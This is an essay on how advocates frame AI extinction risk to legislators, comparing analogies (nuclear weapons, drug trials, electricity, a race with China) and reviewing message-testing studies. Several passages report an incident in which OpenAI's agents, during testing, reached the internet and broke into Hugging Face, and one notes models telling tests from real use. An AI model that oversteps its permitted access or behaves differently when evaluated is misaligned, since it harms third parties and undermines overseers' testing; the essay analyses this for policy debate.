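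The 2023 statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war only as a priority. It did not say which remedy AI needs, and those two dangers call for very different ones, since governments can negotiate with an enemy but not with a virus. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, rejected even the grouping in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk. He called nuclear and biological war real risks that people understand, and compared the risk of extinction by AI to that of aliens landing tomorrow. But how well people understand a danger doesn't determine how likely it is. Governments had no experience of nuclear war either when they first had to decide what to do about the bomb.

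### How much a metaphor can do

*AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2023, collects 55 analogies for AI. Its author, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works, how people relate to it, what people use it for, or what side effects it has. He argues that such analogies influence policy at five stages: what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems reach the regulators' agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislators and courts apply the law.

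Some of his best examples come from the internet. The US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea and air, which helped expand its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. People who compare data to oil tend to treat it as the property of whoever extracts it, while those who compare it to sunlight want everyone to share it. A court may shield a developer from liability for what its chatbot writes if the court likens the chatbot to a search engine rather than an author.

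The effect has limits. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" mostly recommended tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Yet most of the second group still preferred law and order. If AI policy is similar, a good comparison might win over a few undecided committee members but would not persuade a sceptical committee.

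Maas does not pick a best metaphor. He thinks a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That seems too generous, since he also warns that an analogy can attribute characteristics to a technology that it doesn't have. His practical advice is more useful. He says anyone who hears a comparison should ask which features it stresses, which it hides, and which agencies would end up in charge. For example, he says that if legislators treat AI as a product, they will use product-safety law, which does not address risks that arise during development.

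### The argument from other dangerous industries

ControlAI's version of the comparison is unusually explicit. García Martínez asks parliamentarians why AI should be treated differently from other high-risk sectors, and she sets the reasoning out in three lines:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
3. Therefore, AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

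She thinks an opponent can reject it by saying either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is not enough like the other sectors. Not many politicians will argue that bridges are too safe, but quite a few think drug approval is too slow.

To illustrate the second line, she explains that a bridge must withstand several times its maximum expected load, a drug must pass several phases of trials, and aircraft makers stress-test every component before a regulator certifies the plane. She warns that the conversation can drift into the example's field. For example, a member who once sat on a health committee may spend the remaining half hour on drug trials.

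The argument also needs a premise that she leaves out, explaining why the existing standards are justified, because its second line describes what governments do and its conclusion is about what they should do. Presumably the standards are justified because passengers and patients cannot check the product themselves and a mistake could kill many of them. This applies to AI only if AI could kill many people, which a sceptic about extinction doubts. The argument therefore cannot show that AI is dangerous, but it is useful with listeners who already think so, because consistency then requires them to support standards for AI too. Since the summer of 2026 it has also been easier to make without mentioning extinction, because an AI company's own tests led to a break-in at another company.

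### What would count as proof?

If a legislator accepted the argument and asked for a law like those for bridges or medicines, her drafters would face several difficulties.

An engineer can state a bridge's margin of safety as a number. If the bridge would fail under 900 tonnes and the heaviest expected load is 300, the margin is three. Nobody has a comparable unit for how close an AI model is to doing something terrible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing book for policymakers, says that there is "no clear baseline as to acceptable levels of performance in high-risk settings". It adds that existing tests often fail to capture how a system will perform under attack or when the stakes are high.

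Drug trials rely on statistics instead of a safety margin. If 3,000 patients take a drug and it kills none of them, the death rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no deaths would be only 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, if a drug kills none of n patients, its death rate is very probably below about 3 ÷ n. This inference assumes that later patients resemble those in the trial and that the drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. The second assumption may not hold for AI models, because Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

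Even with honest results, testing can't easily rule out rare failures. A company may run a model millions of times a day, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a thousand failures in every million runs. To show by testing alone that catastrophic failures happen less than once in a billion runs, the company would need about three billion trials without one.

Aircraft makers have the same problem, but they can calculate the rate of very rare failures from the failure rates of the parts, without having to observe those failures in flight. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in ten billion flights. AI developers cannot make this kind of calculation because nobody can yet divide a model into parts with known failure rates.

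AI differs from medicines and aircraft in other ways too. A drug regulator approves a medicine for a particular disease, but people use the same AI model for recipes, contracts and hacking. An AI regulator would therefore have to approve either each use or the model's abilities in general. An airline can ground an unsafe aircraft, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot get the copies back.

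The most awkward mismatch is that AI may cause harm before there is a product to sell, as OpenAI's prototype did when it attacked Hugging Face. The rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs are a closer model because they apply during the research.

These differences are reasons to write a different law rather than none. A product that is hard to test, impossible to recall, and able to do damage while its makers are still working on it needs more care than a bridge does. But the differences also make the slogan harder to put into practice than it sounds.

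### Treaties and inspectors

Campaigners who want a worldwide ban usually have the precedent of nuclear weapons in mind, but that record is mixed. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* recounts that the Baruch Plan, the first attempt to bring the bomb under international control, failed, and that the test-ban and non-proliferation regimes came later. Governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first bomb. Hinton told reporters that Congress had about one year to act.

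A treaty's effectiveness also depends on its enforcement. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has limited enforcement mechanisms, while the convention on chemical weapons has an international organisation to oversee it. Biological weapons are no less frightening than chemical ones, so how frightening a weapon is does not determine how well governments police it.

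Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think the nuclear comparison fails on this point. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they write that nuclear non-proliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are well known and, by their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

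This is a strong objection to any plan to stop an existing ability from spreading. It is weaker against a limit on training the next, more capable generation of models, because that currently takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo a regime that relies on a single bottleneck.

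They also prefer to compare AI with encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. The example supports distrust of controls on software, but the comparison is limited because testing encryption software never led to a break-in at another company.

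They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before the harm has happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal processes of government. A licensing law that Congress passed in the usual way would not bypass those processes. The criterion about responsibility fits misuse, in which a criminal does harm with somebody else's tool, but in July 2026 the agents that did the damage belonged to the company that such a law would have restricted.

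In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin names three obstacles to controlling advanced AI the way governments have controlled other dual-use technologies: compliance is hard to verify, states will follow their own interests, and AI's benefits make restraint politically difficult to sustain. He concludes that governments should shape AI development and build resilience instead of trying to prevent it.

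Some strategists draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They expect major powers to deter each other, with each ready to sabotage a rival that tries to dominate through AI. A briefer who says "AI is like nuclear weapons" may therefore be thinking of inspections while the lawmaker is thinking of deterrence.

### A briefing in the language of national security

Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim wrote the briefing book for the Federation of American Scientists, and the Future of Life Institute funded the longer report behind it. According to the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026), the views are the authors' own. The book applies a scheme that national-security analysts use for many kinds of danger, rather than telling legislators that AI is like something else. In this scheme, risk depends on threat (who might act, and with what intentions and abilities), vulnerability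 (where a system could fail or be misused) and consequence (how much harm would follow).

The Federation of American Scientists uses a cyberattack as an example. AI raises the threat by reducing the time, money and skill that people who already mean harm need for an attack. The vulnerabilities are complex digital systems and employees who fall for personalised messages. The consequences of one breach can spread to other systems, and in a crisis a government may misread an attack and escalate.

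Analysts often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody attacks a power company this year, a 10% chance that the attack succeeds, and a loss of $500 million if it does. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $10 million. Halving any of the three figures halves the expected loss. This appeals to legislators because they can work on reducing vulnerability without settling an argument about the threat.

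The scheme suits extinction less well. Nobody can put a value on that consequence or recover from it, so only threat and vulnerability can be reduced. The definition of threat also does not quite fit loss of control. It mentions actors from governments to terrorist groups, but in July the actors were a company's own agents, which were trying to pass a test. It was easier to recognise the vulnerabilities, which were a flawed software service and several alerts that OpenAI's staff did not follow up.

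The briefing book describes three views of AI (overhyped, on its way to superintelligence, or powerful but "normal") and does not choose between them. It suggests questions for anyone who proposes a policy, including what evidence would change their mind and whether it will arrive in time to act on. Its recommendations, such as better testing, early-warning indicators, stricter rules for the most capable systems and help for defenders, are meant to make sense under all three views. They do not include the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for, which makes sense only if AI is on its way to superintelligence.

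### Electricity and the internet

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the "normal" view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after redesigning their buildings around production lines and changing how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however quickly the models improve.

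Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, because a reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it, and many countries turned against the technology. Hinton also compared AI to nuclear power when he called the Hugging Face attack a "small Chernobyl". But fallout from Chernobyl drifted across much of Europe, and OpenAI's failed test first hurt another company.

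They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled whether it would. They therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a high priority and to prepare to withstand many kinds of harm.

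They also see a dilemma that a compromise would not solve. Restricting who may build powerful AI could contain a superintelligence, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, the same restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. Encouraging open models would spread that power and help defenders, but could leave a superintelligence uncontained.

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly accepted their economic argument and disputed the rest. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. As Narayanan and Kapoor summarise his essay, he agrees that jobs will change slowly but thinks the risks from hacking and biology justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, they concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. The history of electrification is therefore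 weak evidence about safety, and their case on safety depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

Others object to the word "normal". In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still felt "pretty abnormal". A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell liked the label as a catchphrase but expected people to misread it, and pointed out that the argument does not count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A legislator who has heard only the title may well conclude that AI needs no laws.

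### Did 2026 change their minds?

In September 2025 the authors restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The attack on Hugging Face ten months later is a clear counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing the model that did most of it.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments looks weaker. In the original essay they imagined a robot that takes an order to fetch paperclips so literally that it steals them. They expected its owners to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more. But OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and the company was running the tests again in July. Still, part of their account held up. Hugging Face found and stopped the intruders itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended stronger defences at the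 places that attackers target.

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded at length in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, who had largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

The same month, Narayanan commented on an Anthropic chart that showed AI systems doing more of the company's research. He said it did not imply that an intelligence explosion was approaching, because people still do the work between the tasks they can specify and hand over. But he added that people could lose control in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without them, and that this loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power used in training. A year earlier, the two had said that they did not discuss self-improvement much because they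 did not expect it to lead to superintelligence. Narayanan has not joined the campaigners, but he now agrees with many of them that a law on closed loops could be useful.

### Racing China

Advocates of restraint in Washington most often hear AI development compared to a race with China. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress rejected in 2025, warned that America would lose the race without the ban. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a more serious version of the argument. They say the two countries compete because they want different world orders, and that AI is a way to gain and use the power to shape the world order. If they are right, a country that slows down risks much more than its companies' profits.

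People who reject the comparison between AI and electricity may still support a race to develop AI. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it, and concludes that the United States and the West must therefore keep control of AI's direction. Two legislators who both consider AI as momentous as the bomb could vote differently, one for a treaty and the other for a Manhattan Project.

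In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control*, on his blog Long Walls, Hochberg writes that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI. He also writes that these systems are developing "a mind of their own", which makes it incredibly important to control their spread.

A small example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or pace themselves. Each gets 3 points if both pace and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Now suppose that racing by either country creates a danger of losing control of AI, which lowers each country's score by 2 points on average.

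| Your choice | Your points if the rival paces | Your points if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, no shared danger | 3 | 1 |
| Race, no shared danger | 4 | 2 |
| Pace, shared danger | 3 | −1 |
| Race, shared danger | 2 | 0 |

Without the shared danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. When the danger is included, each does best by copying the other, so both would choose to pace if they could be sure the other would. With these numbers, this change happens once the danger lowers each country's score by more than one point. Much of the disagreement between people who talk about a race and people who talk about extinction is about the size of that loss. The word "race" leaves it out, because in most races one runner's fall doesn't bring down everyone else.

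It is also doubtful that the race has a single finishing line. RAND describes the competition as a pentathlon, with races to develop general intelligence, gain military power, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the world's AI ecosystem and manage large-scale risks from AI. A safety law might slow a country in one race and help it in another. Narayanan and Kapoor, who find the talk of an arms race "shrill", noted in 2025 that nearly all of this talk was about building models, and that they had seen no matching rush to use AI carelessly.

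None of this gives either government a reason to hold back alone. In the example, the country that holds back while its rival races does worst, so an American legislator who fears loss of control still needs a way to know what is happening in Chinese data centres. Nuclear inspectors can check this for uranium, but for AI, verification is the first obstacle on Koonin's list.

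## Does leading with extinction persuade people or put them off?

Advocates have to decide how early to mention extinction. García Martínez brings it up in the first minutes of a briefing. Other campaigners who are just as worried about it would rather begin with jobs or children, because they think the word "extinction" makes people stop listening. Researchers and campaign groups have run several *message tests*, which are surveys or experiments that compare people's reactions to different messages. The results seem to contradict one another, mostly because the tests measured different things.

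A message about AI can change whether people believe AI might kill everyone, how much they worry, whether they act, and which laws they support. These don't always go together. A smoker may believe that cigarettes kill, worry very little, keep smoking, and still vote to ban smoking in restaurants.

A trial on another subject found that messages can improve attitudes without changing behaviour. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of short text defending protest rights on around 3,500 British adults. All five improved attitudes to protest rights compared with an unrelated text, and three made people more willing to act. Only one, which described successful protests, changed what people did. It raised the share who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP by just two percentage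 points.

### Belief

AI Impacts, the research group behind the largest survey of AI researchers, tested arguments for extinction risk on the American public in 2024. It polled about 570 people in four informal rounds, with 500 in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again. One of the eleven was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music.

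In the main round, 65% of people did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human affairs getting out of control, for example through catastrophic new tools or the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents were less effective, including one about a "second species", a version of the gorilla comparison. But only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could have changed the order.

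The music argument was among the worst at raising people's estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they agreed that AI will make a lot of music. People can call an argument compelling without changing their minds, and several of the other tests rely on that kind of rating.

The argument from expert opinion, which some advocates open with, did worst. One good explanation, offered by a commenter on the results, is that the text put the experts' estimate at about 5%. The public's median estimate before reading was 11%, so most readers who trusted the experts had a reason to become less worried. A briefer who hands over a list of signatories avoids this problem because the list contains no number.

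In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. After reading them, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them, and 12 kept them the same. This result is relevant to legislators because they will also hear counterarguments sooner or later.

People may change their minds more when they can talk to somebody. In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment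 if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same percentage range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because the ranges were up to 20 points wide and the median moved from one range to the next. People who had heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates.

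| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate beforehand was already ten times that of the AI researchers Grace surveyed. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the true change was smaller. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to give higher answers. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Still, most of the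 parliamentarians García Martínez met were new to the subject, and her meetings lasted about as long as the talk, so the result is at least some evidence that such meetings can change beliefs.

### Concern

Many people who believe in the risk do not worry about it much. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes an American poll in which 22% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life. People believe in many distant dangers without worrying much about them day to day, especially when they can't see what they could do about them. The article treats the gap as a puzzle, however, because it holds that everyone who thinks extinction is that likely should worry a lot.

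People can also accept that there is a risk but reject the priority that advocates give it. In a survey by the polling group Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction. The group's follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample for their reasons. About 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% said that other problems mattered more, 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet.

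Many of the first group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them might support a law on AI if they weren't asked to rank AI beside nuclear war. Only about 3% of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, the reaction advocates seem to fear most. People may not know or admit their real reasons. Younger respondents were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first.

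### Willingness to act

The best-known evidence against leading with extinction is a survey of 1,063 Americans from October 2025, reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025). The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

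Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children did almost equally well however the researchers phrased them. They appealed especially to women and people over 65, but also worked on people without children.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important, but it can only rank messages against one another. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as the best minus how often they pick it as the worst, so the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero. Even if every message had persuaded everyone to sign a petition, some would still have scored below zero. The test therefore shows that extinction was less compelling than jobs, but not that it put anyone off, because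 there was no comparison group that saw no message.

A theme's score can also depend heavily on one message. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a message in which somebody said AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero. Like mental health, existential risk had only three messages, so better ones might have improved its position. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, however, that the theme mattered more than the tactic, since messages about jobs and children did well in almost any wording.

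They also ran focus groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that did best in the survey may be better at arousing sympathy than at getting people to write to Congress.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has tested action more directly. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it sought funding on Manifund to randomly assign people to read about different harms from AI, then measure their intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign. In March 2026 it published the British results, from a pre-registered trial of 3,467 adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms reportedly scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

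The strongest theme scored exactly 100, so the index presumably measures the others against it, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests that many people will act when given a text to read and something to sign. Like Trippenbach and colleagues, the study ranked extinction last, but it put jobs well behind the environment, which they did not test. The extinction result is more reliable than either team's top theme because both teams found it.

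Surveys have trouble predicting which messages will make people act, because people are poor judges of what will move them. The London School of Economics' *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people said gentle, polite messages would motivate them. But when researchers tested messages on 350,000 people through Facebook advertisements, urgent ones that told people what to do did better. This gives some support to advocates of speaking plainly about extinction. The more effective advertisements also showed floods on people's doorsteps, however, which supports the opposing advice to focus on dangers close to people's own lives.

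An average can also hide a few people who react very strongly. PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the Hugging Face incident, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted news report. They reached 681 the week Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These figures come from the campaign, and there was a lot of other AI news in those weeks. Still, protest movements depend on such people in their early years, and if one person in 100,000 responds to a warning by volunteering, a survey of 1,063 people will almost certainly include none of them.

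### Support for a policy

Engagious, an American firm that runs focus groups, tested scripts on AI risk in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test like these, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel from moment to moment. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four parts:

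1. Problems people already see, such as job losses, data centres, harm to children and lost privacy.
2. An emerging problem, for which the script used the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future catastrophes, including AI threatening humans on its own.
4. Specific laws, such as testing by the Department of Energy, incident reports and a "kill switch".

In the first round, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This may be the most useful result for an advocate who wants one of those policies and has only ten minutes, because she may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. The six did not include a ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show whether people would support one.

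The first script failed to make catastrophe plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. People stopped dismissing the future dangers as scaremongering, and many were horrified. The second script also acknowledged that the subject sounds like Hollywood and dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid. Because of these other changes and the small size of focus groups, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the incident.

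The result fits how the expert argument fared in the AI Impacts polls. Citing eminent people seems to persuade ordinary listeners less than briefers expect. A recent event gives listeners something to picture, though the event may not have to be real. In another test, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, people found a story about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling, although it was the only story not taken from a news report.

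Conservatives in the Engagious groups accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the rules but doubted that the government would enforce them properly.

Most British adults now support regulation too. In a September 2026 Opinium poll, 69% wanted more regulation of AI, 37% wanted development of the most powerful systems paused until safeguards were stronger, and 18% wanted it stopped, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Almost one in four said the warnings had led them to use AI less or give it up. Some of them may not have done so, or may have had other reasons. But the figures don't fit well with the idea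 that talk of extinction only makes the public stop listening.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that the extinction message works too well and draws attention away from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors told people in 2023 to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI "poses risks today". The House of Lords has also called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

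Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments, mostly in the United States. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a sentence or so beneath it, all about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated a range of possible outcomes.

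The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
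|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How serious they would be | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How serious they would be | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

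The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The one decrease, in the second experiment, is the largest change on the ten-point scale and narrowly misses the 5% threshold. It disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question on a larger sample. The most reasonable reading is that the headlines did not make people care less about immediate harms, but may have had a small effect on how serious those harms seemed. The article's title is a little firmer than that. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come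 at the expense of present ones.

The experiment can't settle the whole dispute. A person can worry about two things at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and regulators have limited money. Critics who complain of distraction are often talking about these limits, which the experiment didn't test. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats another charge, that rich countries' talk of existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy at poorer countries' expense. Ratings from British and American volunteers have no bearing on that charge.

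*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that people sometimes use one issue to distract from another, but argues that we should usually expect worries about AI to reinforce each other. A small example is the London march that PauseAI organised in February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. PauseAI's previous London protest had drawn a few dozen. One of the Pull the Plug activists who later disrupted an industry dinner had joined because she feared catastrophe.

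### Why legislators may react differently

All these experiments were on members of the public, whose reactions may be a poor guide to those of legislators. Survey respondents read a sentence or a page alone, while García Martínez's parliamentarians had 45 minutes with someone who could answer their objections. The Harvard audience's experience was more like the parliamentarians', but those people had come because the subject interested them.

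Legislators also have different reasons to act. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that an extinction message feels remote because it has nothing to do with the listener's own life. That may matter less to legislators, whose job includes voting on nuclear deterrence and pandemic plans. A legislator may also find an expert warning useful even if it doesn't change her beliefs, because she can cite it when colleagues call her alarmist. Neither AI Impacts nor Engagious measured this use of warnings.

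A briefer may also need to persuade far fewer people. A mass campaign needs a message that moves the average voter, but a dozen members who care enough to draft amendments may be enough for a briefer. A message that fails to move nine out of ten legislators could still be the best one for recruiting that dozen, though it would be a bad one for winning the final vote. Despite the early warnings García Martínez received about the word "extinction", more than 100 parliamentarians have signed ControlAI's statement.

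Public opinion reaches legislators indirectly, and a climate campaign offers some evidence of how. Volunteers in Britain have held local screenings of a 50-minute film in which scientists bluntly describe a climate and nature emergency, usually followed by a discussion. *How the People's Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), from the British climate research centre CAST, reports that 59% of those surveyed within 80 minutes of the start intended to contact a politician, compared with 74% of those surveyed after more than two hours. Each screening in a constituency was associated with a 17% rise in the weekly odds that its MP would sign the campaign's call. At that rate, five screenings would correspond to roughly double the odds (1.17⁵ ≈ 2.2).

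The people who stay for two hours are probably the keenest, and places with many screenings probably have many environmentalists and sympathetic MPs, so the film cannot account for all of this. The screenings combined an alarming message about an emergency with material on food prices and energy bills, and time to talk. That is closer to what Engagious recommends than to a bare warning or a message about jobs alone.

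### The case for starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues believe the extinction risk is real, so they are arguing about tactics. They think three features of human psychology work against the extinction message. People avoid thinking about their own death and become defensive when reminded of it. They underestimate exponential growth, so they find forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with anything unlike their own experience. All three explanations are plausible, but the survey of 1,063 people tested only which messages they preferred, not why.

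They also point out that internet searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low despite the statements and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported that teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that helped to change opinion although nobody had lived through such a war. They answer that millions of people then remembered bombed cities, so the film did connect with experience.

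The political part of their case is stronger. They argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, insiders and lobbyists decide it, and AI companies have plenty of lobbyists. Public anger about jobs and chatbots, they say, would create demand for regulation, which could then extend to the larger dangers. This last step is a hope, and they have no data on it.

### The case for saying it outright

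The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, favors talking openly about extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons. People are good at noticing when a speaker is really worried about something else. In his experience, officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to substitute concerns such as deepfakes. Laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. And there may not be time to spend years introducing the subject gradually.

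Soares's evidence about officials is anecdotal. At one dinner, he writes, guests who were concerned about AI raised the possibility of terrorists using it, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might arrive within three years. The guests, it seems, had softened their message for an official who already held the stronger concern. But an official who attends a dinner about AI is as unrepresentative as the Harvard audience. Soares admits that he has no expertise in politics, and he doesn't describe the "various occasions" on which he says hiding the concern has already backfired.

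The argument from honesty is persuasive against one version of the gradual strategy. A campaigner misleads parents if she talks to them about chatbots only because she wants limits on training, and would drop them once they were no longer useful. García Martínez's rule against telling different parties different things has the same basis. But a campaigner who sincerely thinks job losses matter can mention them first without being dishonest, as long as she doesn't deny or hide her fear of extinction when somebody asks.

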